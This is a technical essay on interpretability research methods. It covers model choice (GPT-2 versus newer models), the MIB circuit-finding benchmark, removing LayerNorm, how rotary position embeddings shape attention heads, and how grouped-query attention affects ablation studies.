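IOI is the only one of these tasks that GPT-2 small can do. The multiple-choice prompts state that a box is brown, for instance, and ask which of four lettered options gives its colour. GPT-2 scores 6%, well below the 25% expected from picking a letter at random, so it probably often answers with something other than a letter. A researcher can't find the mechanism for a task that the model can't do. *Model Selection Guide*, a chapter of an online textbook, makes the same point about factual recall and recommends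 Pythia models of at least 1 billion parameters for studying it.

Sharkey and colleagues also list studying a broader range of models and model families as an open problem. Someone who has studied only one family can't tell which findings hold for language models in general and which are specific to that family. This is an argument for studying a variety of models, and it would apply equally if everyone switched from GPT-2 to Qwen.

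Nanda recommends both old and new models, for different purposes. In September 2025 he told newcomers to learn the main techniques well enough to code them on a simple model such as GPT-2 small. For models to interpret, he named Alibaba's Qwen3 as a good default family because it comes in many sizes, most of them dense, and each model can answer with or without a long chain of thought, though he added that the best open model changes often. He also warned that conversation formats differ between models, and that using the wrong one can make a model slightly worse and corrupt the results without anyone noticing. This is a small drawback of moving from GPT-2, which has no conversation format.

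By December, Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was choosing problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the team published its new strategy, he described basing the work on proxy tasks on today's models. These are objective tests on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. The team changed course partly because most existing techniques work poorly on behaviours that involve large models, long chains of thought or agents acting in complex environments.

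The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was another reason. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed a model's activations, but in hindsight this taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more from testing whether classifiers built on SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, a prediction that turned out to be mostly false.

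Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic interpretability and the older, more ambitious kind as two separate research orientations, and the DeepMind team doesn't say that work on the ambitious kind should stop. One objection to the team's post was that curiosity drives many important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would be used. This is a good reason to study basic mechanisms without an application in mind, but a weak reason to study them in GPT-2, since a curious researcher could start with Qwen3.

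### What the old models still offer

The best argument for keeping GPT-2 small is that researchers have already worked out circuits in it. The easiest way to test a new method for finding circuits is to check whether it finds ones that are already known.

Mueller and colleagues relied on such earlier work in the part of MIB that tests methods for locating a particular piece of information inside a model. For IOI, they looked for the repeated name and its position in the outputs of GPT-2 small's four S-inhibition heads. When they assigned each head to one piece of information, the best split had three heads for position and one for the name. Methods that picked out directions within the heads' outputs separated the two more accurately than assigning whole heads did. They ran this test only on GPT-2 and left the other three models for later contributors, who would first have to find the corresponding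 heads.

Wang and colleagues' circuit is an incomplete answer key, so a new method that returns a different circuit might be right. A network built around a known circuit provides a more certain answer. MIB includes one, InterpBench, which its developers trained to do IOI using a circuit they had specified in advance. But a circuit that people specified may be easier or harder to find than one that formed in ordinary training.

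Experiments on the old models also take less compute. Exact activation patching of every connection takes a separate run for each one. Mueller and colleagues could do this on GPT-2 small, had to use fewer examples on Qwen2.5 0.5B, and found it impractical on the larger models. Researchers can therefore compare a fast approximation with the exact measurement on GPT-2. Compute is a weaker reason to choose GPT-2 when exact patching isn't needed, because Qwen2.5 0.5B takes up only about 2 gigabytes at ordinary precision and can do tasks that GPT-2 can't.

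Pythia's advantage is its checkpoints and multiple seeds, without which Trott couldn't have compared when previous-token heads form in different training runs.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Researchers can also simplify a small model to make it easier to analyse. LayerNorm is an obvious part to remove. It divides the residual stream by a standard deviation that every component contributes to, so the effect of one component on the output depends on all the others.

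This causes errors in direct logit attribution, a standard way to estimate how much one component directly raises or lowers the score of a token. If $r$ is the final residual stream, $c$ is the component's contribution to it and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the true direct effect is

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\,W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\,W_U$$

Removing $c$ changes the standard deviation, but direct logit attribution keeps it fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that, for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the resulting error was on average 49% as large as the effect itself.

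They then removed the division, replacing the standard deviation, which varies from token to token, with a constant equal to its average. Doing this everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they replaced one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model on web text after each replacement. This took 300 training steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for GPT-2 XL. As a control, they fine-tuned each model the same amount with its LayerNorms left in. The table shows the prediction loss on held-out web text, where lower is better.

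| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Without the control, removing LayerNorm would appear to improve every model, because fine-tuning on this kind of text lowers the loss by more than the removal raises it. A loss gap of 0.025 means that the model without LayerNorm gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on average. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

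The results varied more on other text. Baroni and colleagues also tested the models on the Pile, after filtering out sequences with tokens that don't occur in the fine-tuning data. The models without LayerNorm had losses 0.03 to 0.10 above the best version of each model. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was almost normal, so nearly all of the increase came from a very small number of sequences on which the model was wildly overconfident.

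In the simplified GPT-2 small, the error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% to zero. Attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, didn't become noticeably more accurate, although earlier researchers had expected LayerNorm to cause some of its errors.

The simplified models also don't fully match the originals. GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which earlier work had linked to LayerNorm, are inactive in the versions without it, so Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using these versions as stand-ins.

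### Targets and scope in biology

The philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, whose account of model organisms in biology appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), draw a distinction that helps with this dispute. An organism's representational target is the phenomenon researchers use it to study, and its representational scope is the range of other species to which they project the results.

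An organism can be excellent for studying one phenomenon even if the findings extend to few other species. Physiologists studied nerve signals in the squid because its very large axon made the measurements much easier. Philosophers call such a species a Krogh organism, after the physiologist August Krogh, who held that many problems are most convenient to study in some particular animal. Biologists don't usually generalise from these species as they do from fruit flies or mice. GPT-2 without LayerNorm resembles a Krogh organism, since its appeal is that it makes one measurement exact.

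Scope can also differ from one target to another in the same organism. In GPT-2, the evidence for a wide scope is much stronger for induction heads than for the detailed IOI circuit. Lorenzo Sartori, another philosopher discussed in the entry, argues that scientists must justify each projection case by case, because successful projections from one feature of an organism don't make its other features representative. On this view, the question of whether GPT-2 generalises is too broad to answer.

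Biologists expect flies and humans to share machinery partly because both inherited it from a common ancestor. The comparison with language models is also weak here, because Llama inherited none of GPT-2's weights. Developers start each new base model from random weights, so any mechanism it shares with GPT-2 had to form again because the architecture, the text or the training task was similar enough to produce it. Evidence that a mechanism depends on a detail of one of these, such as GPT-2's position vectors, is therefore a reason to doubt that it will carry over. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are an exception, since they start from the same weights.

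Breeders remove natural variation from laboratory strains so that experiments give the same result everywhere, which can make the animals less representative of other species. GPT-2 small is an extreme case because every laboratory has an identical copy of one trained model. If an attention head took on its role through an accident of that training run, every group that looks for it will find it, and their agreement is no evidence that the head exists in other models.

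Interpretability researchers could do most of their work on a few shared models and still learn a lot about how widely their findings hold from a modest number of studies on other models. Biology has a similar pattern. In the journal *Genetics*, species outside the standard set accounted for only 25% of articles in 2010 but 75% of the diversity of organisms studied.

Some findings are useful even if they don't apply to other models. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than carrying digits as a person might, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. This one network shows that training can produce a procedure nobody had expected, even if no large language model adds this way.

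### How methods rank on GPT-2 and on newer models

If GPT-2 small is a good place to test methods, the methods that do best on it should also do best on newer models. MIB allows a direct check, because Mueller and colleagues ran many of the same circuit-finding methods on IOI in all four models.

Each method ranks the connections between components by importance. Keeping the top fraction $k$ of them gives a circuit $\mathcal{C}_k$. Everything outside the circuit gets the values it would have on a counterfactual prompt, such as one with different names. If $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{N}$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness and the method's score are

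$$f(\mathcal{C}_k) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\right| dk$$

CMD stands for circuit-model distance. A score of 0 means that circuits of every size reproduce the model's behaviour exactly.

Exact edge patching swaps in one connection's counterfactual value at a time and measures the change in $m$. Edge attribution patching estimates this change from the slope of $m$. If an activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the counterfactual one, the estimate is

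$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is much faster but inaccurate when $m$ doesn't change in a straight line. Versions with integrated gradients reduce the error by taking the slope at several points between the two prompts. The table gives CMD scores on IOI for these and other methods.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
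| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| With integrated gradients, over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| With integrated gradients, over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | Not run | Not run |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
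| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Exact edge patching ranks first on GPT-2 but came ninth of the ten methods tested on Qwen, and ninth again on Qwen's multiple-choice task. It also scored lowest on InterpBench at identifying the connections in the circuit that the developers had built in. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of examples may be to blame, and point out that the method measures each connection separately, which may be a poor guide to what happens when many change at once. So it isn't clear how much of the drop on Qwen comes from the model itself.

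The rest of the ranking carries over well. Apart from exact patching, the same four methods lead on GPT-2 and Qwen, and the same two come last. Mueller and colleagues could run seven of the ten methods on Gemma and Llama, and the top three are again the same as on GPT-2. Someone who chose a method with integrated gradients because of its GPT-2 score would have chosen well for IOI in every model.

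However, GPT-2 is a poor guide to how much methods differ on newer models. On GPT-2, plain attribution patching ties with the versions that use integrated gradients, but on Qwen it falls well behind them. Information flow routes, which links components whose outputs and inputs are similar, does much better than random circuits on GPT-2 but worse than random on Gemma and Llama. A version of attribution patching that substitutes average values scored a mediocre 0.29 on GPT-2 and 0.04 on Llama.

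The ranking of methods can change with the task, even on the same model. On IOI in Llama, the three edge attribution methods in the table all score 0.01. On the harder science questions, plain attribution patching scores 0.18, while integrated gradients scores 0.22 when applied over inputs and 0.37 over activations. GPT-2 small gets 3% of these questions right, so researchers could not have found these differences by testing the methods on it.

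The same is true of MIB's results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On the multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues tried to locate the model's answer in its hidden vectors. Averaged over layers, they succeeded 84% of the time in Gemma by selecting from the vectors' ordinary dimensions and 73% by selecting SAE features. In Llama the figures were 86% and 80%. Current models can't always be compared on the same test either. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the circuit comparison for arithmetic because those models split numbers into single digits, whereas Llama reads a two-digit number as one token.

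GPT-2 small is therefore a reasonable first test for a method, provided that a second test follows on a model that can do harder tasks. MIB doesn't test whether GPT-2 small's circuits resemble those of other models. A method could be equally faithful to GPT-2 and Llama and still find a different circuit in each, so a model can be good for testing methods but poor for drawing conclusions about other models. Someone who uses GPT-2 only to test methods has little to disagree about with someone who studies Qwen3 to learn how current models work. The main disagreement arises when one of them offers a GPT-2 circuit as evidence about models that nobody has checked.

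The work on LayerNorm had a correction of this kind. In 2025 Baroni and colleagues concluded from experiments on GPT-2 that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports the same loss increase of 0.03 for GPT-2 XL but concludes only that "these models" can do without LayerNorm once training is over.

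## Rotary position embeddings and findings about attention heads

A previous-token head has to distinguish the token just before the current one from all the others. In GPT-2, it can use the position vectors in the residual stream. Models with rotary position embedding (RoPE) have no such vectors, so their previous-token heads must do this another way.

### How the rotation works

RoPE splits a head's query into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$ it turns the arrow by the angle $i\theta$, where $\theta$ is a fixed number of radians per token, called the pair's frequency. It turns the matching pair of the key at position $j$ by $j\theta$. If queries and keys are rows of numbers, turning a pair by an angle $\phi$ means multiplying it by

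$$R(\phi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\phi & \sin\phi \\ -\sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{pmatrix}$$

The pair's contribution to the attention score is the dot product of the two turned arrows:

$$\big(q\,R(i\theta)\big)\cdot\big(k\,R(j\theta)\big) = q\,R(i\theta)\,R(j\theta)^\top k^\top = q\,R\big((i-j)\theta\big)\,k^\top$$

The last step holds because turning forward by $i\theta$ and back by $j\theta$ is the same as turning once by the difference. Write $d = i-j$ for the distance between the tokens, and let the original arrows of the query and key point at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The contribution is then

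$$|q|\,|k|\cos(d\theta + \alpha - \beta)$$

The score now depends on the positions only through $d$, so the same query and key get the same score at positions 5 and 6 as at positions 905 and 906.

A head adds up these contributions over all its pairs, and each pair rotates at its own frequency. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completes a full turn in about 6 tokens, while the slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token and takes roughly 60,000.

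### Why one frequency isn't enough

Suppose a head has a single pair, which turns by 1 radian per token. The lengths of its query and key multiply to 10, and the query's arrow lies 1 radian behind the key's. Its score at distance $d$ is $10\cos(d-1)$, which is highest at distance 1. The table shows this score, the score of a slower pair that turns by 0.1 radians per token, and their sum.

| Distance | Fast pair: $10\cos(d-1)$ | Slow pair: $10\cos(0.1(d-1))$ | Sum |
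|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 5.4 | 9.95 | 15.4 |
| 1 (previous token) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 9.95 | 15.4 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 17.9 |
| 45 | 10.0 | −3.1 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

The fast pair separates the previous token well from its neighbours, but it has turned almost full circle by distance 7. With that pair alone, the previous token would get only 1.5 times as much attention after the softmax as the token seven back. Adding the slow pair raises that ratio to 8.5 and removes the false peak at distance 45. The slow pair would be useless alone, because it scores the current and previous tokens almost equally. At distance 64 both pairs are close to a whole number of turns, so the head needs a still slower pair to rule out that token. Real heads often have 64 or 128 frequencies.

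### A different matrix for every distance

Write $e$ for a token's word vector in GPT-2 and $p$ for its position vector. Leaving out LayerNorm, biases and scaling, a first-layer head's score multiplies out into four terms:

$$(e_i+p_i)W_QW_K^\top(e_j+p_j)^\top = e_iW_QW_K^\top e_j^\top + e_iW_QW_K^\top p_j^\top + p_iW_QW_K^\top e_j^\top + p_iW_QW_K^\top p_j^\top$$

The last term depends only on position, so a researcher can compute it from the weights for every pair of positions and check whether it peaks at the previous token. They can also swap one position vector for another, or remove it, and see how the head's behavior changes.

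With RoPE, the rotation sits between the two weight matrices. If $R_d$ turns every pair by $d$ times its frequency, the head uses a different query-key matrix at each distance:

$$M_d = W_Q R_d W_K^\top = \sum_t \big(\cos(d\theta_t)\,A_t + \sin(d\theta_t)\,B_t\big)$$

Here $A_t$ and $B_t$ are fixed matrices for frequency $t$. The product $W_QW_K^\top$ equals $M_0$, the matrix for a token attending to itself. Every sine is zero in that case, so the product contains none of the $B_t$. In the example, $10\cos(d-1)$ equals $5.4\cos d + 8.4\sin d$, and the product would contain only the cosine part. Someone who analysed it as in GPT-2 would wrongly conclude that the head prefers the current token. Examining both $A_t$ and $B_t$ for each frequency avoids this error.

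*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compared previous-token heads in seven models that between them use three ways of encoding position. It scored each head using the eigenvalues of $W_QW_K^\top$, which are real for a matrix that only stretches vectors and complex for one that also rotates them. The score is the share of the eigenvalues' total size that comes from their imaginary parts. The table shows where each model's five strongest previous-token heads ranked among all its heads by this score.

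| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi, which adjusts the score by distance | 26 |
| Pythia-410M | RoPE on a quarter of each head | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of each head | 85 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE on the whole head | 79 |

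The heads do the same job in all seven models, but only the RoPE models build them from rotations. Li's explanation is that a GPT-2 head can match neighbouring position vectors much as it would match words. The sample is small, with only one fully rotary model and one ALiBi model. Li also didn't test the explanation by removing GPT-2's position vectors.

### Fast rotations for position, slow ones for meaning

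The example suggests that heads should use fast pairs to find neighbours. Slow pairs should suit heads that look for a particular kind of word, because a fast pair would change the score whenever the word moved by a token or two. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found this division in Gemma 7B in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* They measured the average size of each query and key pair on ten Shakespeare quotations, and most layers had much larger values in the slow pairs.

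Two heads in the first layer stood out for using the fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, whatever the words are. In another head, a token that follows an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and all other tokens attend to the marker that opens the text. Barbero and colleagues think this head uses fast pairs to check the previous position and a band of slow pairs to find the opening marker. The size of a pair sets only an upper limit on its effect on the score, so these measurements don't prove that the head depends on those pairs.

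Later work provides more direct tests. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) defines a head as positional if shuffling the tokens leaves its attention pattern unchanged, and as symbolic if the pattern moves with the tokens. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) reports that changing which frequencies heads can use controls their performance on positional and symbolic tasks. Gemma's apostrophe head fits neither definition neatly because it depends on both the word and its position.

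In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back. On a plot with a row for each query and a column for each key, this attention forms a diagonal line, or slash. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B all had heads that put at least 10% of their attention on a single distance from 0 to 4 tokens back, averaged over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens. Most of these heads kept more than half of that share on random tokens, so the pattern hardly depends on what the text means.

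In these heads, the queries and keys are almost the same for every token before RoPE rotates them. In each model, a single direction accounted for over 90% of the squared length of either the queries or the keys, on average. The lengths and starting angles in the cosine formula are therefore nearly constant, and distance alone determines the score, as in the worked example. By contrast, a GPT-2 head that matches position vectors needs queries that differ between positions.

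Cheng and colleagues then stopped the rotation of six frequencies at a time. Stopping the fast frequencies weakened the slashes most, stopping the medium ones weakened them mildly, and stopping the slow ones had the least effect. This causal test supports Barbero and colleagues' account in three model families.

Models with RoPE differ in how they produce the constant queries. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings share a direction, which the heads' weight matrices pick out. Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect in Qwen2.5 to large bias terms that the model adds to queries and keys.

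### The two halves of the induction circuit

RoPE affects previous-token heads and the induction heads that rely on them in different ways.

A previous-token head is a slash head at distance 1. To test whether induction depends on the rotations in these heads, Li removed the sine terms from each head in three models, one head at a time. Without these terms, a head scores a token $d$ places back the same as one with the same content $d$ places ahead. In each model, the head that raised loss on an induction task the most when altered was one of the two strongest previous-token heads.

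| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 2.24 | 59% → 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 | 57% → 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.91 | 74% → 40% |

The probabilities implied by the losses show that much of the induction remains, although Li's abstract says it was eliminated. Removing the sine terms from other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, perhaps because several heads perform the same function.

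A trained model may depend on these terms even if it could have learned to work without them. Li also trained small two-layer transformers with a penalty that drove the sine terms to zero. These models took about 1.4 times as long to form the induction circuit but eventually performed just as well. Their previous-token heads used only cosine terms and still attended most to the token one place back. Cosine terms alone give a symmetric score, so a peak one place back comes with an equal peak one place ahead. The second peak does no harm because a language model can't attend to later tokens.

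The induction head has to find a match at any distance, so it should do best if its scores hardly change with distance. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measured this from the weights, without running any text through the model. Unlike an analysis of $W_QW_K^\top$ alone, the method takes RoPE into account. It compares the matrix at distance 0 with the matrices at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's context length:

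$$\rho = \text{average over } d \text{ of } \frac{\lVert M_d - M_0\rVert^2}{\lVert M_0\rVert^2}$$

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A head with $\rho = 0$ gives the same score at every distance tested, whatever the text. Bento compared $\rho$ with the heads' induction scores on repeated random sequences in four models.

| Model | Rank correlation between $\rho$ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall in the ranking by $\rho$ |
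|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

Induction heads tend to be among the heads that RoPE affects least. A low $\rho$ isn't enough to identify an induction head, since other heads that match content can also have a low $\rho$. A head with a high $\rho$ may still ignore position on a particular text. The four models have no bias terms in their queries and keys. In a model such as Qwen2.5, where large biases help create the slash pattern, an analysis of the weight matrices alone would miss part of the mechanism.

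The connection between the previous-token head and the induction head also seems to carry over. For three induction heads in GPT-2 and three in Pythia-410M, Li measured how strongly each earlier head's output matrix overlaps with the induction head's query-key matrix. In all six cases, the model's main previous-token head had the strongest overlap of the 60 to 176 earlier heads. This shows that the weights line up, but showing that information takes this route would require patching the individual paths. Li leaves that test to future work.

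### Very large values in queries and keys

RoPE models also have clusters of unusually large query and key values that GPT-2 lacks. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions of a head's queries and keys that were more than five times as large as the head's average. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other RoPE models, these dimensions cluster in similar places across heads, mostly among the slow pairs. The clusters are also absent from GPT-Neo and OPT, and from the RoPE models' value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate.

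Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entry in each query and key with an average value while the model read the prompt. The table shows accuracy before and after this change on three tasks: solving school maths problems, finding a code hidden in filler text, and answering simple questions about cities from memory.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Hidden code in a short prompt | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
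| Gemma 2 9B | 81% → 15% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% → 4% | 100% → 9% | 99% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% → 16% | 100% → 9% | 98% → 82% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values matter mainly for using information in the prompt, and much less for recalling facts. That fits with slow pairs carrying meaning, but the experiment doesn't isolate this role well. As a control, they replaced the smallest values, which had almost no effect, but replacing a very large value disturbs a head far more than replacing a small one. Accuracy at labeling film reviews as positive or negative fell from about 95% to between 2% and 11%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. General damage may also explain some of the other losses.

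### How absolute position gets back in

If a head's rotations depend only on distance, any sensitivity to absolute position must come from the residual stream. RoPE adds no position vectors there, but the rule that tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens can create similar information. For example, a head that attends equally to every token so far gives the first token half of its attention at the second position and a hundredth at the hundredth. The strength of the first token's signal in the head's output therefore indicates roughly how far into the text a token is.

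In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much of the variation in attention scores absolute position explains beyond what the distance between tokens explains. In Llama 3.2 3B, absolute position explained another 1.4% on average. The figure was 30% for queries among the first five tokens and 0.3% for those after the 200th. When they let tokens also attend to later ones, the average fell to about a third in Llama and about a tenth in Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B.

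Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappeared to the softmax, which divides by a sum with more terms at later positions, and the rest to the residual stream. But they measured each head's scores before its softmax, so that softmax can't have affected them. The part that disappeared must have come from earlier layers, whose outputs do depend on the softmax, so it also reached the head through the residual stream.

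This position information is hard to remove. In Llama 3.2 1B, Ruscio and colleagues removed the single direction in the residual stream that best predicted position, and the effect on attention scores fell by only 3%. Removing 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. In GPT-2, a researcher can delete the position vectors before the first layer, but some position information could still form as it does in Llama.

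Image models show a similar difference. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) finds that models with absolute encodings add position once at the input, while RoPE models build it through attention across many layers. Later layers can rebuild position information even if the early layers have no rotations. A single direction or layer may therefore be the wrong place to look for position in both text and image models.

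### Layers without position encoding

Some designs alternate RoPE layers with layers that have no position encoding. In the layers without it, $W_QW_K^\top$ is the correct matrix at every distance, so GPT-2-style weight analysis works unchanged. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without position encoding can't attend purely to the previous token. Their counterexample is a text with repeated tokens, which such a head can't tell apart. In ordinary text, earlier layers may supply some position information, but the RoPE layers are the natural place to look for previous-token heads.

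Barbero and colleagues also trained versions of Gemma 2B with some or all of RoPE removed. On Wikipedia text, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.46 with full RoPE and 4.86 with no position encoding. Removing rotation from only the slowest quarter of the dimension pairs gave a slightly better 4.44, as expected if those pairs carry meaning and rotation only disturbs them.

Leaving the fastest quarter unrotated also gave 4.46, although it was slightly worse than full RoPE on a second dataset. This is surprising if previous-token heads need fast pairs. The fastest remaining pair turned by about 0.1 radians per token. At that speed, a single pair would need scores about 90 times as large to separate neighbouring tokens as sharply as the fastest pair in full RoPE. The models presumably used another mechanism, as Li's small transformers did when he suppressed their sine terms.

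### Which GPT-2 claims need redoing

The GPT-2 claims that still hold in models that use RoPE are about what attention heads do, for example that previous-token heads pass information to induction heads. Claims about how a head selects which token to attend to need new evidence whenever position is involved, and so do methods that rely on position vectors.

Activation patching needs particular care in RoPE models because the result can depend on whether a query is copied before or after the rotation. Suppose a researcher copies a previous-token head's query from position 5 to position 9. In GPT-2, if the head works by matching position vectors, it should attend to position 4. In a RoPE model, the head also attends to position 4 if the query is copied after the rotation. But the two queries are nearly identical before the rotation, so copying one then leaves the head attending to position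 8. A researcher who tried only this version could wrongly conclude that the query has no effect on where the head attends.

One claim about the IOI circuit needs retesting in RoPE models. In GPT-2 small, the signal from the S-inhibition heads depends more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself, and that position could come from a copied position vector. A RoPE model has no such vector to copy. *RoVE* (2026) points out that standard RoPE applies position to attention weights but not to the values that heads copy. A head could therefore pass on a location only if earlier layers had already written it into the residual stream.

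Xu's ablations showed that S-inhibition heads matter for indirect object identification (IOI) in Pythia 1B, which uses RoPE, but did not show whether the heads carry information about the repeated name, its position, or both. Researchers could test this by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that change either the name or its position, but not both. If only the name mattered, the heads would serve the same function as in GPT-2 but use different information.

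## Grouped-query attention and how concentrated circuits are

Grouped-query attention (GQA) makes groups of attention heads share key and value projections, which were separate for each head in GPT-2. Two papers from May 2026 claim that this affects how a model divides work among its heads, but they disagree about whether it concentrates the work or spreads it out. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, concludes that circuits in GQA models depend on far fewer heads. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report that the most important single head matters less in GQA models than in models without sharing. Neither comparison is reliable, mainly because of how Venkatesh counts heads and how Usama and Chang label models.

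### How heads share keys and values

GPT-2 uses multi-head attention (MHA), with separate keys and values for every head. GQA keeps $H$ query heads but has only $G$ key-value heads. Each key-value head serves a group of $r = H/G$ neighbouring query heads. Counting from zero, query head $h$ therefore uses key-value head $g = \lfloor h/r \rfloor$. If $d$ is the length of a query, the head computes

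$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j}\!\left(\frac{q^h_i \cdot k^{g}_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v^{g}_j W^h_O$$

The only change from GPT-2's formula is that the keys and values have the index $g$ instead of $h$. Setting $G = H$ makes the two indices equal and gives MHA, while $G = 1$ gives multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced the versions with $G$ between 1 and $H$.

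Sharing keys and values saves memory when a model generates text. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the model stores their keys and values instead of recomputing them. For each token it stores $2 \times \text{layers} \times G \times d$ numbers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, $G = 2$ key-value heads per layer and $d = 128$, which gives the 14,336 numbers per token listed in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). If each of its 12 query heads had its own keys and values, the figure would be 86,016. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for a text of 32,768 tokens take up 0.9 gigabytes with sharing and would take up 5.6 without it, compared with about 3 gigabytes for the model's weights.

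The chip has to load all these numbers again for every new token, so sharing also saves time. Ainslie and colleagues tested this on T5 XXL, an older Google model. They averaged the key and value matrices within each group of heads and then trained the model for another 5% of its original training steps. Time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds with MHA to 0.28 with eight key-value heads and 0.24 with one. The average score on seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks was 47.2 with MHA, 47.1 with eight heads and 46.6 with one, so eight heads gave most of the gain in speed with almost no loss in quality.

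### What counts as one head

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six query heads share each key-value head. Each of the six has its own queries and output matrix, so they can attend to different tokens and write different things into the residual stream. But they all match their queries against the same keys and read the same 128 numbers from any token they attend to.

Ablating a head can therefore mean removing the output of one query head, which leaves the other five working, or zeroing the values that head reads, which removes the output of all six. In GPT-2 the two operations have the same effect.

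Suppose one model uses MHA and another uses GQA, and in each, six heads in one layer contribute equally to a task. In the GQA model, the six heads form a group. A researcher who removes the outputs of individual heads would need to ablate five heads in either model to destroy 80% of the effect. A researcher who zeroes values would still need five ablations in the MHA model but only one in the GQA model. The GQA circuit would therefore look five times as concentrated, even though the six heads contribute equally in both models.

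Researchers can easily change a whole group of query heads by accident. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) reproduces a widely used interpretability library's code for GQA. By default, the library holds one set of values per key-value head and copies it to the query heads only when it computes their outputs, so intervening on the values changes the whole group. The setting "ungroup_grouped_query_attention" makes the copies earlier, which lets researchers alter the keys or values of a single query head.

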